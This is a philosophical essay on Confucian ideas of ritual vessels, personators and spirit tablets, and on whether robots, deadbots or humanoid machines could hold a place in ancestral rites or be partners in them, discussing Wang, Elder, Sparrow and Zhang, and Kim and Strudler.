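*Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Dao*, builds a Confucian account of technology partly on this passage about storing rites. Its complaint about earlier work is that philosophers have mostly taken a tradition's values and applied them to technology, without asking how the tradition itself understood the relation between people and the things they make. The article revives three early ideas to fill that gap:

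- **Creating vessels from images.** The phrase goes back to the *Book of Changes*, where an early commentary describes sages who took the idea for nets, boats and other inventions from the figures used in divination.
- **Evoking moral feelings through things.** In the *Record of Rites*, Confucius's disciple Ziyou explains that some parts of a rite restrain people's feelings, while others deliberately introduce objects to arouse them. Mourning clothes are the usual example.
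- **Embedding the rites into vessels.** This is the *Zuozhuan* idea, extended from bells and harness to technology in general.

On this account, technology helps to shape how people perceive the world and act in it. A robot would be a good example, though applying the account to robots is an inference. Suppose a robot at a family banquet always serves the oldest guest first and holds out each dish with both hands. Its designers have built a rule of precedence into it, and a child at the table might learn the rule by watching. But designers can build any rule into a machine. A ticket barrier applies a rule about who may pass, and nobody has reason to revere it. A robot that embodies a rule therefore merits reverence only if the rule belongs to a rite that deserves respect.

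### Consecrating a vessel

Early Chinese ritualists had a procedure for bringing a new object into the temple. The "Zaji" (Miscellaneous Records) chapter of the *Record of Rites* first describes the rite for the temple building. The officiants put on ceremonial dress. A butcher wipes a sheep clean, carries it up to the middle of the roof and, facing south, cuts it so that the blood runs down the front. The officiants then kill chickens for the gate and the side rooms, and report to the ruler that they have finished. In the last rite, the officiants consecrate each of the temple's named vessels with the blood of a young boar when craftsmen complete it.

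"Named" seems to exclude ordinary crockery. Zheng Xuan, a second-century CE commentator, took the phrase to mean the grander kinds of wine vessels. The chapter also says that the ruler inaugurates his own main chamber without blood when it is finished, because blood is a means of dealing with the spirits. The chamber had no part in the sacrifices, even though it could cost far more than a wine jar.

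The procedure supports Fingarette's account of vessels by confirming that expense didn't make an object sacred. But it also complicates his account, because the vessel was consecrated before it had held any offering. The community had set it apart for a future role, so its status didn't depend only on what it was doing at a given moment. A robot could presumably acquire a role in the same way, through a public act that assigned it to a rite, and it would keep that role when switched off.

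### Which robots could have such a place

A warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packer. If it breaks down, another robot or a person with a trolley can do the job, and the customer gets the same parcel. People want the robot only to deliver bins. Its owner has good reasons to maintain it, but nothing in the Confucian material on sacrificial vessels gives the owner a reason to revere it.

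Every spring, a robot might carry the dish of millet from the kitchen to the altar in a family association's ancestral hall. It might be the same model as the robot in the warehouse. Whether it deserves different treatment depends on the ceremony, and the early texts suggest several conditions for this.

The family must have a reason other than the robot for holding the ceremony. If a manufacturer invents a rite to advertise a product, the robot is the point of the occasion and serves nothing beyond itself. Confucius remarked of a drinking vessel that no longer matched its name, "A gourd that is not a gourd – is it a gourd?" (6.25). Eno connects the remark with the use of correct names to cover up incorrect conduct, and "sacrificial robot" could easily become such a name.

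The robot's part must also belong to the rite, as the dish's does. One way to check is to imagine a cousin pushing the millet in on a trolley instead of the robot. If the family would remark only that this was slower, the robot is just equipment for carrying food, but if they would feel that someone had left out part of the ceremony, the robot has its own place in the rite. A new robot could take over that place when the old one wore out, just as a new dish could replace a broken one.

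The people holding the ceremony must also be entitled to hold it, and in a suitable style. In Confucius's home state of Lu, three powerful families had an ode about the king and his lords performed while the dishes were cleared from their ancestral sacrifices, and he asked what such words had to do with their halls (3.2). The dishes were fine, but the families lacked the rank for the ode. A modern family has no feudal rank to exceed, but it can still hire an expensive humanoid robot to impress the neighbours, and Confucius preferred frugal rites to extravagant ones (3.4).

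The worshippers must also mean what they do. *Book XXII. Kî Thung or A Summary Account of Sacrifices*, another chapter of the *Record of Rites*, holds that sacrifice doesn't come to a person from outside but "has its birth in his heart". The family must meet this requirement, but the robot need not, because vessels such as millet dishes were never expected to be sincere. If the family watch television in the next room while the robot goes back and forth, there is no sacrifice for it to take part in.

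The last requirement is harder to meet, because a robot can damage a ceremony by doing its job well. In *Why Confucianism Matters*, Wong argues that an ethics of technology should take account of how the rites communicate, form people's character and serve an aesthetic function. A robot might serve the aesthetic function very well by carrying the dish gracefully. But suppose that a teenage grandson used to carry it, and that he learned to take the occasion seriously by walking slowly with a full dish in front of his relatives. Giving his task to the robot would make the rite look better, but the rite would then do less to form his character.

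*Rituals and machines* (2019) discusses a general version of this danger, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling: people lose moral skills when technology removes the occasions for practising them. The article recommends "the ritualizing of machines" as a response. In the ancestral hall, that might mean a robot that brings the dish to the door and waits for the grandson to take it. The robot would then have a fixed place in the ceremony, and the grandson would keep practising his part.

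Rites also include everyday manners, so the distinction between a robot in the hall and one in the warehouse isn't completely sharp. If the packers got into the habit of greeting their robot at the start of each shift, and the greeting became part of how they showed respect for one another's work, the robot would have a small place in a rite. A habit of patting the robot for luck would not be enough, because it need not express anything to anyone.

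### The lamb and the straw dogs

The story of the lamb that Zigong wanted to save shows that a ceremony may be worth keeping even when little of it is left. According to the traditional explanation, the rulers of Lu had stopped attending the new-moon ceremony generations earlier, but officials still supplied the lamb, which Zigong considered a waste of livestock. Zhu Xi explained Confucius's reply by saying that while the lamb remained, people could still recognise the rite and might one day restore it, but without the lamb the rite would disappear altogether.

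Someone could defend a robot in a nearly deserted temple on the same grounds, if the last few members of the congregation left it to carry the offering each month so that the form survived. This is a fair argument, but the lamb couldn't perform the ceremony, so the ruler's absence remained obvious. A robot that carried the dish, bowed and recited the words would make the congregation's absence easier to overlook, and perhaps easier to continue.

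Honour of this kind did not help the lamb, whose role in the rite was to be killed. *Mencius* 1A7 describes a terrified ox being led to slaughter so that its blood can consecrate a bell, which receives the honour but feels nothing. The ox is spared only because the king happens to see it and tells his servants to use a sheep instead. Ritual honour can therefore conflict with concern for a creature's interests.

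A ritual object can also lose its honour abruptly. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection that often makes fun of Confucius, describes the straw dogs used in sacrifices. Before the rite, people kept the dogs in a bamboo box and wrapped them in embroidered cloth, and the personator and the invocator fasted before handling them. Afterwards, passers-by trod on the dogs' heads and backs, and someone gathered them up to light a cooking fire. According to the text, anyone who put a used dog back in its box and slept beside it would have nightmares.

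The speaker, a music master called Jin, is attacking Confucius for trying to revive the rites of dead kings, which he compares to used straw dogs. The passage isn't a guide to sacrifice, and its hostile author may have exaggerated how differently the dogs were treated afterwards. But the comparison works only if readers accept that an object can deserve great care before a ceremony and none after it. Nobody in the story wrongs the dogs, and the only mistake is to keep honouring them once the sacrifice is over.

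A family could honour a robot as a vessel, dressing it in silk for the spring rite at the ancestral hall, and send it for scrap the next day, unless the rite had its own rules about what to do with it. Its place in the ceremony would not protect it even if engineers later found good evidence that it could suffer, just as a sacrificial lamb's place does not protect the lamb. Anyone defending a robot's interests would need to show that it has some, and then argue from those. The advantage is that a family can honour a robot as a vessel without first settling whether it has a mind.

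A sacrificial object can be honoured for longer than the straw dogs were. Many Zhou bronzes are inscribed with the wish that the owner's sons and grandsons treasure and use them forever. A descendant who smashed one would wrong the ancestor who had it made and the relatives who expected to inherit it, but not the bronze itself. Similarly, a cousin who wrecked the robot before the spring rite would owe his apology to the family.

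## The view that a robot can stand in for the dead

The most honoured figure at an ancestral sacrifice was the personator, who sat in the dead person's place and ate the offerings. When families stopped using personators, an inscribed wooden tablet replaced them, and a few philosophers now think a machine could fill the same role. They became interested in the idea because of deadbots, AI systems that imitate a particular dead person, usually based on the messages and photographs that person left behind. A robot in this role would receive reverence meant for the dead person, so its own worth would hardly matter.

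### Personators, tablets and portraits

According to the Chinese Text Project's *Ji Tong*, the *Record of Rites* chapter on sacrifice, a grandson acted as the personator of his dead grandfather. The man offering the sacrifice therefore faced north, as an inferior does, and served his own son. This was meant to teach sons how to serve their fathers, and it worked only because everyone knew that the personator was the worshipper's son, even while he was treated as the worshipper's father.

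The personator took on his role at the temple gate. He was one of the ruler's subjects until he entered, when he gained the full standing of a ruler and the actual ruler became a subject or a son. When a ruler sacrificed, he went out to meet the animal but not the personator, because onlookers could have misunderstood which of them owed deference to the other. The boundary was less sharp in practice. Under another rule in the *Record of Rites*, which JainQQ reproduces in Legge's translation, officers and even the ruler should get down from their carriages when they meet a personator on his way to the temple.

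Mencius explained this etiquette by the position a person occupies (6A5). One of his followers was losing an argument about whether righteousness comes from inside or outside a person. Mencius told him to ask his opponent whether he respects an uncle or a younger brother more, and then which he respects more when the younger brother is personating an ancestor. The brother then receives the greater respect because of his position, and only until he gets up.

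It is less clear what connects the personator to the ancestor. *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (Wang, 2026) quotes an explanation from one of the Cheng brothers, eleventh-century philosophers whose work Zhu Xi developed. He says that a person's spirit scatters after death, and that a filial son who seeks it needs a personator so that the spirit will partake of the food and a tablet so that it has something to rest on. On this account the spirit eats through the personator. An older saying in the *Ji Tong*, that the personator also eats what the spirits have left, fits this account less well. If the spirits have had their share before he starts, he seems more like the first guest to eat after them than the means by which they eat.

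A tablet only gives the spirit a seat, and nothing about it resembles a person. Cheng Yi (1033–1107) created the standard design, which Zhu Xi adopted in his manual *Family Rituals*. Two upright pieces of chestnut wood fit together and stand on a base. The base is four Chinese inches square for the four seasons, and the tablet is twelve inches high for the twelve months. A panel hidden inside carries the dead man's titles and name, which never change. The whitened front gives his relation to the current head of the household, and the family washes this off and rewrites it when the next generation takes over.

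Once the tablet is made, a ritual is needed to install the spirit. In Zhu Xi's version, a good calligrapher writes the inscription at the graveside just after the burial, and the invocator asks the spirit to leave its old resting place for the new one. Later custom added the "dotting" of the tablet (*dianzhu* 點主). The writer leaves off the top stroke of the character *zhu* 主, so that it reads *wang* 王, "king", and a guest of some standing adds the missing dot in red, often going over it in black. In some places the red contained blood from the eldest son's finger. As with the boar's blood on a new temple vessel, a public act changed how people had to treat the object but not what it could do.

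Wang builds his proposal on two changes in this history. In the Warring States period, the personator system collapsed and tablets replaced it. From the Tang and Song dynasties onward, families also sacrificed before portraits. Wang's article describes portraits and tablets as coexisting, although its English abstract describes portraits as replacing tablets. According to *(Re)animating the ancestors* (Sparrow and Zhang, 2025), painters were supposed to produce a "true likeness" of someone who had recently died, or to "recapture" the appearance of someone long dead. Some shrines now use photographs, and a few use digital displays that show several pictures in turn.

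### Wang's sacrifice robot

Wang Zhenhui, a doctoral researcher in philosophy at Tsinghua University, starts from a saying in the *Analects* that a worthy man thinks of reverence when he sacrifices and of grief when he mourns (19.1). He asks how deadbots affect that reverence and grief.

Therapists have often treated grief as a pain to relieve, but on Wang's account Confucians value it as a moral feeling that mourners should express fully and then bring to a stop. A deadbot can help them do both. A daughter who sees and hears her father as if he were there may realise more sharply that he is gone, and weep. The conversation may also console her, as meeting the personator once consoled mourners, and let her say what she regrets not having said.

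Everyday use can reverse these effects. Someone who grieves too much keeps going back to the bot and suffers the loss again each time, while someone who grieves too little half-believes the dead person lives on in digital form and stops missing them. Wang's example of someone who swings between the two is Martha in the television series *Black Mirror*, who orders a robot copy of her dead boyfriend and is happy with it until she accepts that it can't replace him. Martha is fictional, so her story isn't evidence of how common either reaction is among real users.

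Wang thinks reverence needs some distance. Traditional memorials show an ancestor at his most dignified, but a deadbot that reproduces his jokes and his temper makes him familiar but does not honour him. If he behaved badly in life, an accurate copy also conflicts with the Confucian habit of passing over people's faults and publicising their merits.

The greater danger is mistaking the copy for the person. Wang borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between standing *for* someone and standing *in* for him. A king's portrait stands for the king but can't do his job, while a supply teacher stands in for a colleague without representing her. A full proxy does both. Ideally a deadbot only stands for the dead, but a widow who gets from it the comfort her husband used to give may begin to let it stand in for him. Wang argues that she then loves whatever can perform the role of husband,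 which disrespects her actual husband by treating him as replaceable.

On Wang's account, an ancestral spirit, by contrast, is a full proxy for the dead person because it consists of that person's own souls, which separate from the body at death. A deadbot is a copy made from data and has no such continuity with the person. Some Western writers call deadbots "digital ghosts", and Wang objects that treating them as replacements for spirits substitutes a technical product for something sacred.

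He traces all these risks to everyday use, in which people treat the deadbot as if the person had never died. Confucius advised respecting ghosts and spirits while keeping them at a distance (6.22), and an app that is ready to chat at breakfast keeps no distance at all. Wang would therefore move the machine into the rites as a "sacrifice robot", which would act the ancestor, as a personator did, and carry the spirit, as a tablet does. He limits its use in two ways:

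- **Sacred places.** The robot could stand in the ancestral hall as an "AI spirit tablet" that complements the wooden ones, or exist as software in a digital ancestral hall where relatives hold a "cloud sacrifice".
- **Sacred times.** Families would use it at fixed points in the funeral and at the seasonal sacrifices. The *Record of Rites* warns that people who sacrifice too often grow weary and irreverent, and that people who sacrifice too seldom grow lazy and forget.

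Wang explains why a spirit would come to a machine by citing the principle that spirits are not tied to any single object (*shen wu zhuan yi* 神無專依), which scholars of the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912) used to defend portraits. If a spirit can rest on a wooden tablet, it can also rest on a painted scroll and, he argues, on a robot. The robot would also combine the responsiveness of a personator, the durability of a tablet and the visual likeness of a portrait. He calls this a cultural throwback because it would bring back the personator in a new form.

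The principle removes an objection, but it doesn't show that the spirit comes. By the same reasoning, a spirit could rest on an ordinary piece of furniture. The inscription, the invitation at the graveside and later the dot single out one piece of wood as the tablet. Wang leaves the design of the sacrifice robot to ritual specialists and developers, who would presumably need a similar way to single out the robot, perhaps by marking it with a dot.

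The Cheng passage that Wang quotes also poses a problem for him. Cheng says that a spirit seeks out its own kind, that human beings are one kind, and that blood relatives are a closer kind within it. A robot is neither human nor a relative, but neither is a wooden tablet, and Cheng accepted tablets. The requirement therefore presumably applies only to the personator, through whom the spirit eats. A robot might then serve as a tablet but not as a personator, which is the role Wang most wants to revive.

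Wang could answer with a remark he also quotes from Zhu Xi, who held that an ancestor's spirit has dispersed but keeps a slight connection with the spirits of his descendants, so they can reach it by worshipping with complete sincerity. If the connection runs through the worshippers, the object in front of them needn't be related to the ancestor. A robot would then be allowed, but so would a plain tablet, and the robot's face and conversation would do nothing to bring the spirit.

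Wang suggests dividing digital sacrifice into a core module that follows existing funeral and sacrificial customs and an optional one that lets users choose how often and in what way they interact with the machine. The optional module seems to readmit the everyday use that he wanted to exclude. Unless the designers set an upper limit, a widower could talk to a simulation of his dead wife every evening, just as he could with an ordinary deadbot.

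Wang also rejects limiting deadbots to medical devices for people with prolonged grief disorder or to temporary aids. He thinks switching one off at the end of its term would amount to a "second death". But the *Family Rituals* already gave households a decent way to retire an ancestor's seat. They kept tablets for four generations and buried older ones at the grave, and a family could retire a robot with similar ceremony.

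He admits that his argument presupposes Confucian beliefs about spirits, which many modern readers don't hold. He says rites should restrict the use of deadbots even without those beliefs, because machines that enter deeply into daily life would confuse family relations.

### Ritual use without belief in spirits

This fallback brings Wang close to a position he criticises. Elder (2019), in *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?*, defends the ritual use of such chatbots without assuming that any spirit is present. Her main example is a bot that Eugenia Kuyda built in 2016 from more than 8,000 lines of text messages by her dead friend Roman Mazurenko. One friend asked it whom it loved most, and it replied "Roman", which the friend thought was exactly like him. Mazurenko's mother approved of the bot, but it worried some of his friends.

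Elder considers the worries that such a bot may keep mourners from moving on, be a poor substitute for living company, and teach people to value friends only for their conversation. She responds mainly by drawing on Xunzi, who defended mourning rites as human inventions that give shape to feeling. He described a rite in which the host drinks with an "impersonator of the dead" as if the deceased were joining in the toast, and weeps afterwards as if the deceased had left.

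Several pieces of advice follow from this. In Xunzi's account, mourners moved the corpse a little farther away each day, so Elder suggests that mourners today might have shorter and less frequent access to the bot as time passes. She also allows for lasting use, for example by someone who wants to show his children what it was like to talk to their great-grandfather. Friends and family should take part, because a mourner alone with a bot may withdraw from everyone else. Developers shouldn't aim at photorealism, or at bots that can pass for human in conversation. Like the grave goods that nobody was supposed to use, the bot should leave it obvious that the person has died.

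Wang thinks this account faces a dilemma. If worshippers take the actor for the dead person, they make the mistake he warns against. If they don't, the rite is a hypocritical performance. He thinks the only way out is for the spirit and the personator to really become one, so that when the personator has had enough to eat, the spirit has too.

The charge of hypocrisy is weak. A hypocrite pretends to have feelings he doesn't have. A man who says good night to a photograph of his dead wife knows it is a photograph, but he misses her and deceives nobody. Elder's mourners could treat a bot the same way.

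Belief in spirits may even make the other danger worse. Suppose an uncle asks the sacrifice robot whether to sell the family house, and it answers in his father's voice. Wang dismisses everyday talk with a deadbot as an algorithm's "pseudo-dialogue", but the same kind of software produces the answer in the ancestral hall. A family that believes the spirit is in the robot has more reason than a sceptical one to treat the answer as the father's decision. Personators were less likely to cause this problem because the ritual manuals gave them little to say, and Elder describes the thanks they expressed for the dead as scripted. A script would also make a sacrifice robot safer, but the robot would then lose most of its advantage over a recording.

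*Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* reaches a conclusion close to Elder's without relying on Confucian premises. It argues that a relationship with a bot can't truly continue the one with the dead person, though it might support the bond the mourner still feels. Many psychologists now consider such bonds healthy, whereas earlier psychologists wanted patients to detach themselves from the dead.

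The two approaches differ most over difficult parents. In *AI, Grief and Mourning*, a talk on the newer chatbots built on large language models, Elder (2025) lists venting frustration about a troubled relationship as one of their valuable uses. A son might need to call his dead father a bully. This could do the son good, but it would be out of place at a sacrifice, where he is supposed to honour his father.

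### Who does the remembering

Sparrow and Zhang expect Chinese families to soon use digital emulations in ancestor veneration. A family could replace the photograph or spirit tablet in a physical shrine with a tablet computer and talk to the ancestor there, or relatives who live far apart could meet an avatar in a virtual shrine. A virtual cemetery for visitors with headsets and gloves appeared in Hong Kong in 2016.

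They reject the objection that a devoted child needs no external aid to remember a parent, because it would also rule out photographs and shrines. Their main worry is that an emulation may weaken filial piety if filial piety grows through the effort of remembering. A photograph prompts a daughter to recall how her father talked, but an emulation reproduces his speech, so she doesn't need to recall it herself.

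The *Record of Rites* supports them, though they don't cite these passages. According to the *Ji Tong* chapter, the king himself guided the plough for the sacrificial grain, and the queen tended silkworms for the robes. They had plenty of people who could do this work, but did it themselves to show their sincerity. Worshippers also spent ten days preparing their minds. In the *Ji Yi*, another chapter on sacrifice, they think about where the dead used to sit, how they laughed and what they enjoyed, until by the third day of the strict vigil they can see them. In the Chinese Text Project's version of the *Ji Yi*, when King Wen, a founder of the Zhou dynasty, speaks his dead parent's name, it is as if he sees the parent.

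Early ritualists therefore did want a vivid likeness of the dead, but the worshipper had to produce it in his own mind. A robot that reproduces the dead person's laugh on the morning of the sacrifice does this work for him, much as a hired ploughman would have done the king's ploughing.

Sparrow and Zhang also think that an emulation would distort memories. It would reproduce a person as he was at one time in his life, probably from what he did online, and talking with it regularly could crowd out memories of him at other ages. They concede that this matters less for distant ancestors whom nobody alive remembers. A great-granddaughter has no memories of him to displace, and the emulation could give her something to remember him by. So the technology seems least harmful to descendants who never knew the dead person and most harmful to his children, who are probably the most likely customers.

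They also raise a problem about whom the rite is for. An ancestor's avatar would be one more character in a world of mostly fictional avatars, and the sacrifice might no longer reach the actual person. One of the main purposes of ancestor veneration is to bring relatives together in the same hall, and a virtual shrine could defeat that purpose, although Wang praises digital ancestral halls for overcoming the limits of space. An emulation in a physical shrine would serve this purpose better, and Sparrow and Zhang suggest that it could even remind the family when to gather.

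### One hair wrong

Cheng Yi raised the best-known traditional objection to likenesses about nine hundred years before deadbots. He thought families shouldn't sacrifice before a portrait unless it was accurate in every detail. If the painter got a single hair wrong, he said, the person receiving the sacrifice was somebody else.

Cheng Yi probably means that a picture belongs to a person by resembling him, so a faulty picture directs the offering to the wrong person. Wang interprets this as a warning against mistaking a picture for the ancestor, but Cheng Yi complains about whiskers and painters and never mentions confused worshippers. On Wang's interpretation, a robot that resembles the dead person more closely is more dangerous because it will fool more people, while on the simpler reading it is safer, and a perfect likeness would be acceptable.

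Even so, a robot does worse by this standard than a painting. A painter has a real face to match, but a deadbot has to produce new sentences, some of them about things that happened after the person died, such as a grandson's divorce. Nobody can check these against what the grandfather would have said, and often there may be no fact of the matter, so each sentence could misrepresent him as a wrong hair does in a portrait.

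Defenders of portraits in the Ming and Qing replied that human feeling can't do without them and that even a sage wouldn't forbid them. Wang quotes the Qing scholar Fang Junshi, who said that a close likeness preserves the ancestor's face, and that even when it is slightly off, the descendant's sincerity still connects him with the ancestor's spirit. Fang thought this made portraits better than personators or tablets.

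Cheng Yi's demand for an exact likeness also looks strange next to the personator, whose face was never exactly his grandfather's. The likely explanation is that a portrait is tied to the ancestor only by its likeness, while the grandson is tied by descent and appointment, and Cheng Yi's own tablet, which depicts no features, is tied by a name. A family could therefore meet his objection by installing a robot under the ancestor's name, with a proper rite, and not relying on its face. They would then have no ritual reason to pay for a realistic face.

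A similar argument about Confucius himself ended in government action. *“Idols” in the Temple* (2009) recounts that until 1530, statues of Confucius received sacrifices twice a year in state-supported temples all over China. Their appearance depended on the titles that emperors had awarded him, so they came to look like Daoist and Buddhist gods. According to Sommer's *Qiu Jun and Iconoclasm in the Ming Dynasty*, the scholar-official Qiu Jun (1421–1495) wanted the statues destroyed and replaced with tablets. He complained that Confucius's height and age changed from one district to the next, depending on the sculptor.

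The minister Zhang Cong carried out the reform in 1530. Inscribed tablets replaced the statues, and Confucius lost his title of king and became "Ultimate Sage and First Teacher". The original temple of Confucius was exempt from the ban on statues. *Confucian Temple Reform in the Mid-Ming* (Ho, 2017) traces many of the reform's ideas to proposals that Cheng Minzheng made in 1488. Confucians had not agreed for most of this history that statues were wrong, but the reformers had a good argument against statues of Confucius. Nobody knew what he had looked like, so every statue of him was an invention.

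A silicone robot of Confucius appeared at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, and *Capital maps humanoid future at 2025 World Robot Conference* (Hao, 2025) shows visitors interacting with it. China Daily's advertorial *Taicang's lifelike humanoid robots bring history to life at World Robot Conference* (2025) identifies the maker as Jiangsu Yunmu Intelligent Manufacturing Technology. According to the advertorial, the robot's face has 26 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and natural "micro-expressions", and the robot can speak several languages and hold open-ended conversations. It recited classical poems at the conference.

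The robot was shown at a trade fair, not a sacrifice, so it wasn't standing in for Confucius in the ritual sense. But it does show what can happen when a robot is made to resemble a real person. Its face is as much a guess as the statues were, and its open-ended dialogue adds new remarks to those his followers recorded. The company's range of more than forty cultural products also includes Snow White. Sparrow and Zhang fear that a real person will become one character in a catalogue, and this is very close to that.

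### Robot, spirit or ancestor

Wang would say that worshippers at a digital sacrifice revere the ancestor's spirit, which rests on the robot. Elder thinks they honour the dead person, whom the bot helps them remember. Neither thinks they should revere the robot itself. People can bow to one thing while honouring another, as the father did at the sacrifice when he bowed to his son, the personator, to honour the ancestor.

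The boy, however, had his own identity outside the ritual. Once the sacrifice was over, his father could send him to fetch water, and the whole family could see that the grandfather had gone. A realistic deadbot has no other identity. It still has the grandfather's face and voice outside the temple, so leaving through the gate can't separate the robot from its role. Wang's restrictions on where and when people use the machine don't settle what it is for the rest of the year. Elder's advice against photorealism addresses the problem more directly, because a robot that has only a few of the grandfather's turns of phrase is easier to see as something other than him.

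How much a robot's likeness to the dead helps depends on what the worshippers do with it. It can help a child picture someone she never met, and it can bring a mourner to tears. It harms reverence when people rely on it instead of remembering for themselves, or when it hides the fact that someone has died. A family that wants to know whom it is honouring could consider what it would do if the robot failed to start on the morning of the sacrifice. Relatives who would carry on with the old wooden tablet are there for the ancestor, while those who would go home probably came to see the robot.

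## The view that a robot can be a partner in rites

In a 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler argued that a robot could join people in rites and have obligations of its own. This gives robots a larger part than carrying the millet dish or standing in for a grandfather, roles in which a robot has no obligations to anyone.

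Kim and Strudler begin with a video in which employees of the robot maker Boston Dynamics kick Atlas, a six-foot humanoid robot, hit it with a hockey stick and push it with a heavy ball. Viewers argued about whether this was wrong. Philosophers who think robots might have moral status usually ask whether robots should have rights. Kim and Strudler accept that a robot can have moral status but deny that rights are the proper way to respect it. They would make the robot a "rites-bearer" instead.

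### Rites without rights

Kim and Strudler define a rite as a sequence of related acts, usually by more than one agent, that has symbolic meaning as a whole. Through these acts the agents recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance toward each other. A rites-bearer is an agent that observes rites.

Their everyday example, borrowed from Fingarette, is a handshake. When two acquaintances meet in the street, one smiles and puts out a hand, and the other does the same, though nobody has ordered her to or pulled her arm. Neither movement is a greeting by itself.

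Kim and Strudler also use the example of ballet, where the dancers need not be beautiful individually because the beauty appears when they all carry out their steps. They think a person's value likewise emerges as she meets the obligations of her roles. If one dancer ignores her steps, another can tell her that she is wrong because the dance requires those steps, rather than because of some property inside the other dancers.

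This affects who is entitled to complain. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people need rights to live with dignity. Suppose Vik humiliates his colleague Matt. An onlooker can say that Vik behaved badly, but only Matt can say that Vik wronged *him*. Feinberg thought only a right could explain this difference.

Kim and Strudler reply with an example from the philosopher Craig Ihara. A basketball team's point guard, who runs the attack, fails to pass to the centre, who is unmarked under the basket. The centre can complain, but so can everyone else on the team, because the guard has hurt their chances of winning. Nobody says the guard violated the centre's right to the ball.

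Kim and Strudler also think that rights make relationships adversarial. If a husband refuses to wash the dishes because he has a right not to, he gives his wife a reason he could equally have given a stranger. They fear that robot rights would set people and robots against each other in the same way. They conclude that society should give robots role obligations but no rights.

The basketball example leaves out the wrong done to an individual player. If a coach hits the centre and the team wins anyway, he has still wronged her, and she can forgive him in a way that her teammates can't. Rights can also go unmentioned in a good marriage and become important only when it goes bad. But both objections assume that the centre and the wife have interests of their own. If a robot has none, a right would have nothing to protect, so the model may suit robots better than it suits people.

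### What is wrong with endangering Atlas

Kim and Strudler apply the model to an engineer who is rehearsing with Atlas for a disaster at a nuclear power plant. She recklessly puts the robot in danger, which jeopardises the project. On their account, this is wrong because she fails to fulfil her role in the shared project, and their explanation doesn't require a right to safety.

They argue that kicking Atlas to test its balance may be fine, but kicking it for fun would corrupt the engineer's character. They also argue that, for now, any idea of a good life for Atlas must depend on human purposes. Atlas exists to extend what people can do, so kicking it as a test is probably consistent with its good life.

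The example works because the danger to the robot is also a danger to the project. If the project were over and Atlas were due for scrap, the engineer would not harm any shared goal by pushing it off a roof to watch it break. Kim and Strudler could still criticise her character, but they could say the same if she smashed an old greenhouse for fun, so the robot's position as a teammate adds nothing to the criticism.

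It would add something if the engineer owed care to Atlas itself. Kim and Strudler say that participants in a rite "owe role obligations to one another". But many philosophers hold that when one party owes a duty to another, the second has a claim on the first, and they call such a claim a right. If the engineer owes care to Atlas, Kim and Strudler seem to have reintroduced rights under another name. If she owes it only to the team, Atlas has the same protection as the team's basketball. Their remark that nobody on the team has individual standing suggests the second answer, which is consistent but makes the robot much less of a partner.

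Confucian roles traditionally place demands on both parties. Confucius told a duke that a ruler should employ his ministers according to the rites and that ministers should serve him with loyalty (*Analects* 3.19). Mencius warned a king that if he treated his ministers like dogs and horses, they would regard him as a stranger (4B3). A minister could therefore withdraw his loyalty from a bad ruler. A robot with obligations but no claims on others could not do the same, and this would matter a great deal if it turned out to have interests.

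### Two ways for a robot to take part

Kim and Strudler concede that the robots of 2023 lacked the mental and emotional capacities that Confucian rites require. They offer two arguments that a robot could still become a participant.

The first relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by how it responds to the world, interacts with other states and produces behaviour. If a robot drew the same inferences as people and acted on them in the same ways, a functionalist would have no reason to exclude it. Kim and Strudler regard this as their main result, but it holds only if functionalism is true and the robot is similar enough to people, and they don't specify how similar it must be.

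The second argument is for people who think that a mind needs consciousness, which robots may never have. Kim and Strudler say that mountains in Japan are so respected that people widely consider it wrong to exploit them commercially. They argue that if a mountain can have sacred status without consciousness, a robot can too.

Kim and Strudler give robots this status because people make robots in their own image. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots and Rights* (2023), a press release about the article, Kim warns that if people don't treat such robots well, "we degrade ourselves". A sceptic may object that an unconscious machine isn't in the human image at all. Kim and Strudler reply that resemblance comes in degrees, and that many religions say God made human beings in his image although they resemble him only slightly. They call this analogy dangerous and describe their whole second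 argument as more exploratory than conclusive.

The mountain example shows only that something can receive respect without being conscious, as a spirit tablet does. It doesn't show that an unconscious thing can take part in a rite. Pilgrims climb the mountain and bow to it, but it does nothing in return, so it isn't a rites-bearer by Kim and Strudler's own definition. A defender could add that a robot, unlike a mountain, can bow back. That is a better argument, but it requires showing that the robot's bow observes the rite and doesn't merely resemble a bow. A further problem with the comparison is that if commercial use violates a sacred mountain, it would presumably violate Atlas too, even though Atlas was built for use.

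The argument about self-degradation gives people a reason not to abuse robots that look like them, but it doesn't support the claim that the robots take part in rites.

Kim and Strudler also cite Confucius's comparison of Zigong to a sacrificial vessel, which they read as Fingarette does. Even if Fingarette's reading is right, the vessel had no obligations. If the millet dish was missing from a sacrifice, the fault lay with the host or his attendants. Zigong could also already perform rites, and comparing him to a dish doesn't imply that the dish could perform them. The passage supports honouring a robot, but it doesn't show that a robot can be a partner in rites.

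### Obligations and the power to fail

A partner in a rite can let the others down. Ihara says that teammates could complain about the point guard's incompetence, her lack of court sense or her selfishness. She can be incompetent without knowing it, for example if she doesn't notice the centre because of poor eyesight. But she is selfish only if she sees that the centre is free and keeps the ball anyway.

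A robot can easily fail in the first way, and so can a valve, because both have a job and a standard for doing it well. This doesn't seem to be enough to give either one an obligation. People do blame someone for some failures that person didn't notice, such as forgetting a parent's birthday, but they assume that the person could have remembered and should have cared enough to.

Kim and Strudler connect rites with morality by quoting Confucius's remark about subduing oneself and returning to the rites (*Analects* 12.1). Subduing oneself requires more than reliable performance, and a robot that bows on time because it can't do otherwise hasn't done it. By the age of seventy, Confucius too no longer had to struggle, since he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the line (2.4). But he reached that point after decades of effort, during which he presumably did overstep it and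 knew that he had.

Language models are harder to classify than valves. A model can state a rule correctly, break it later in the same conversation, and describe its mistake when asked. This looks like a failure to do something it knew it should do. The case for an obligation would be stronger if the model's grasp of the rule had been guiding its conduct when it broke the rule, but the model may have produced its description of the mistake only in response to the later question.

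Kim and Strudler expected no rites-bearing robots until engineers had built "highly neuro-symbolic" ones, which combine neural networks with symbolic AI. They compared neural networks, which learn associations from data, to fast intuition, and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules, to slow reasoning. They thought a rites-bearer would need both because role obligations are general rules.

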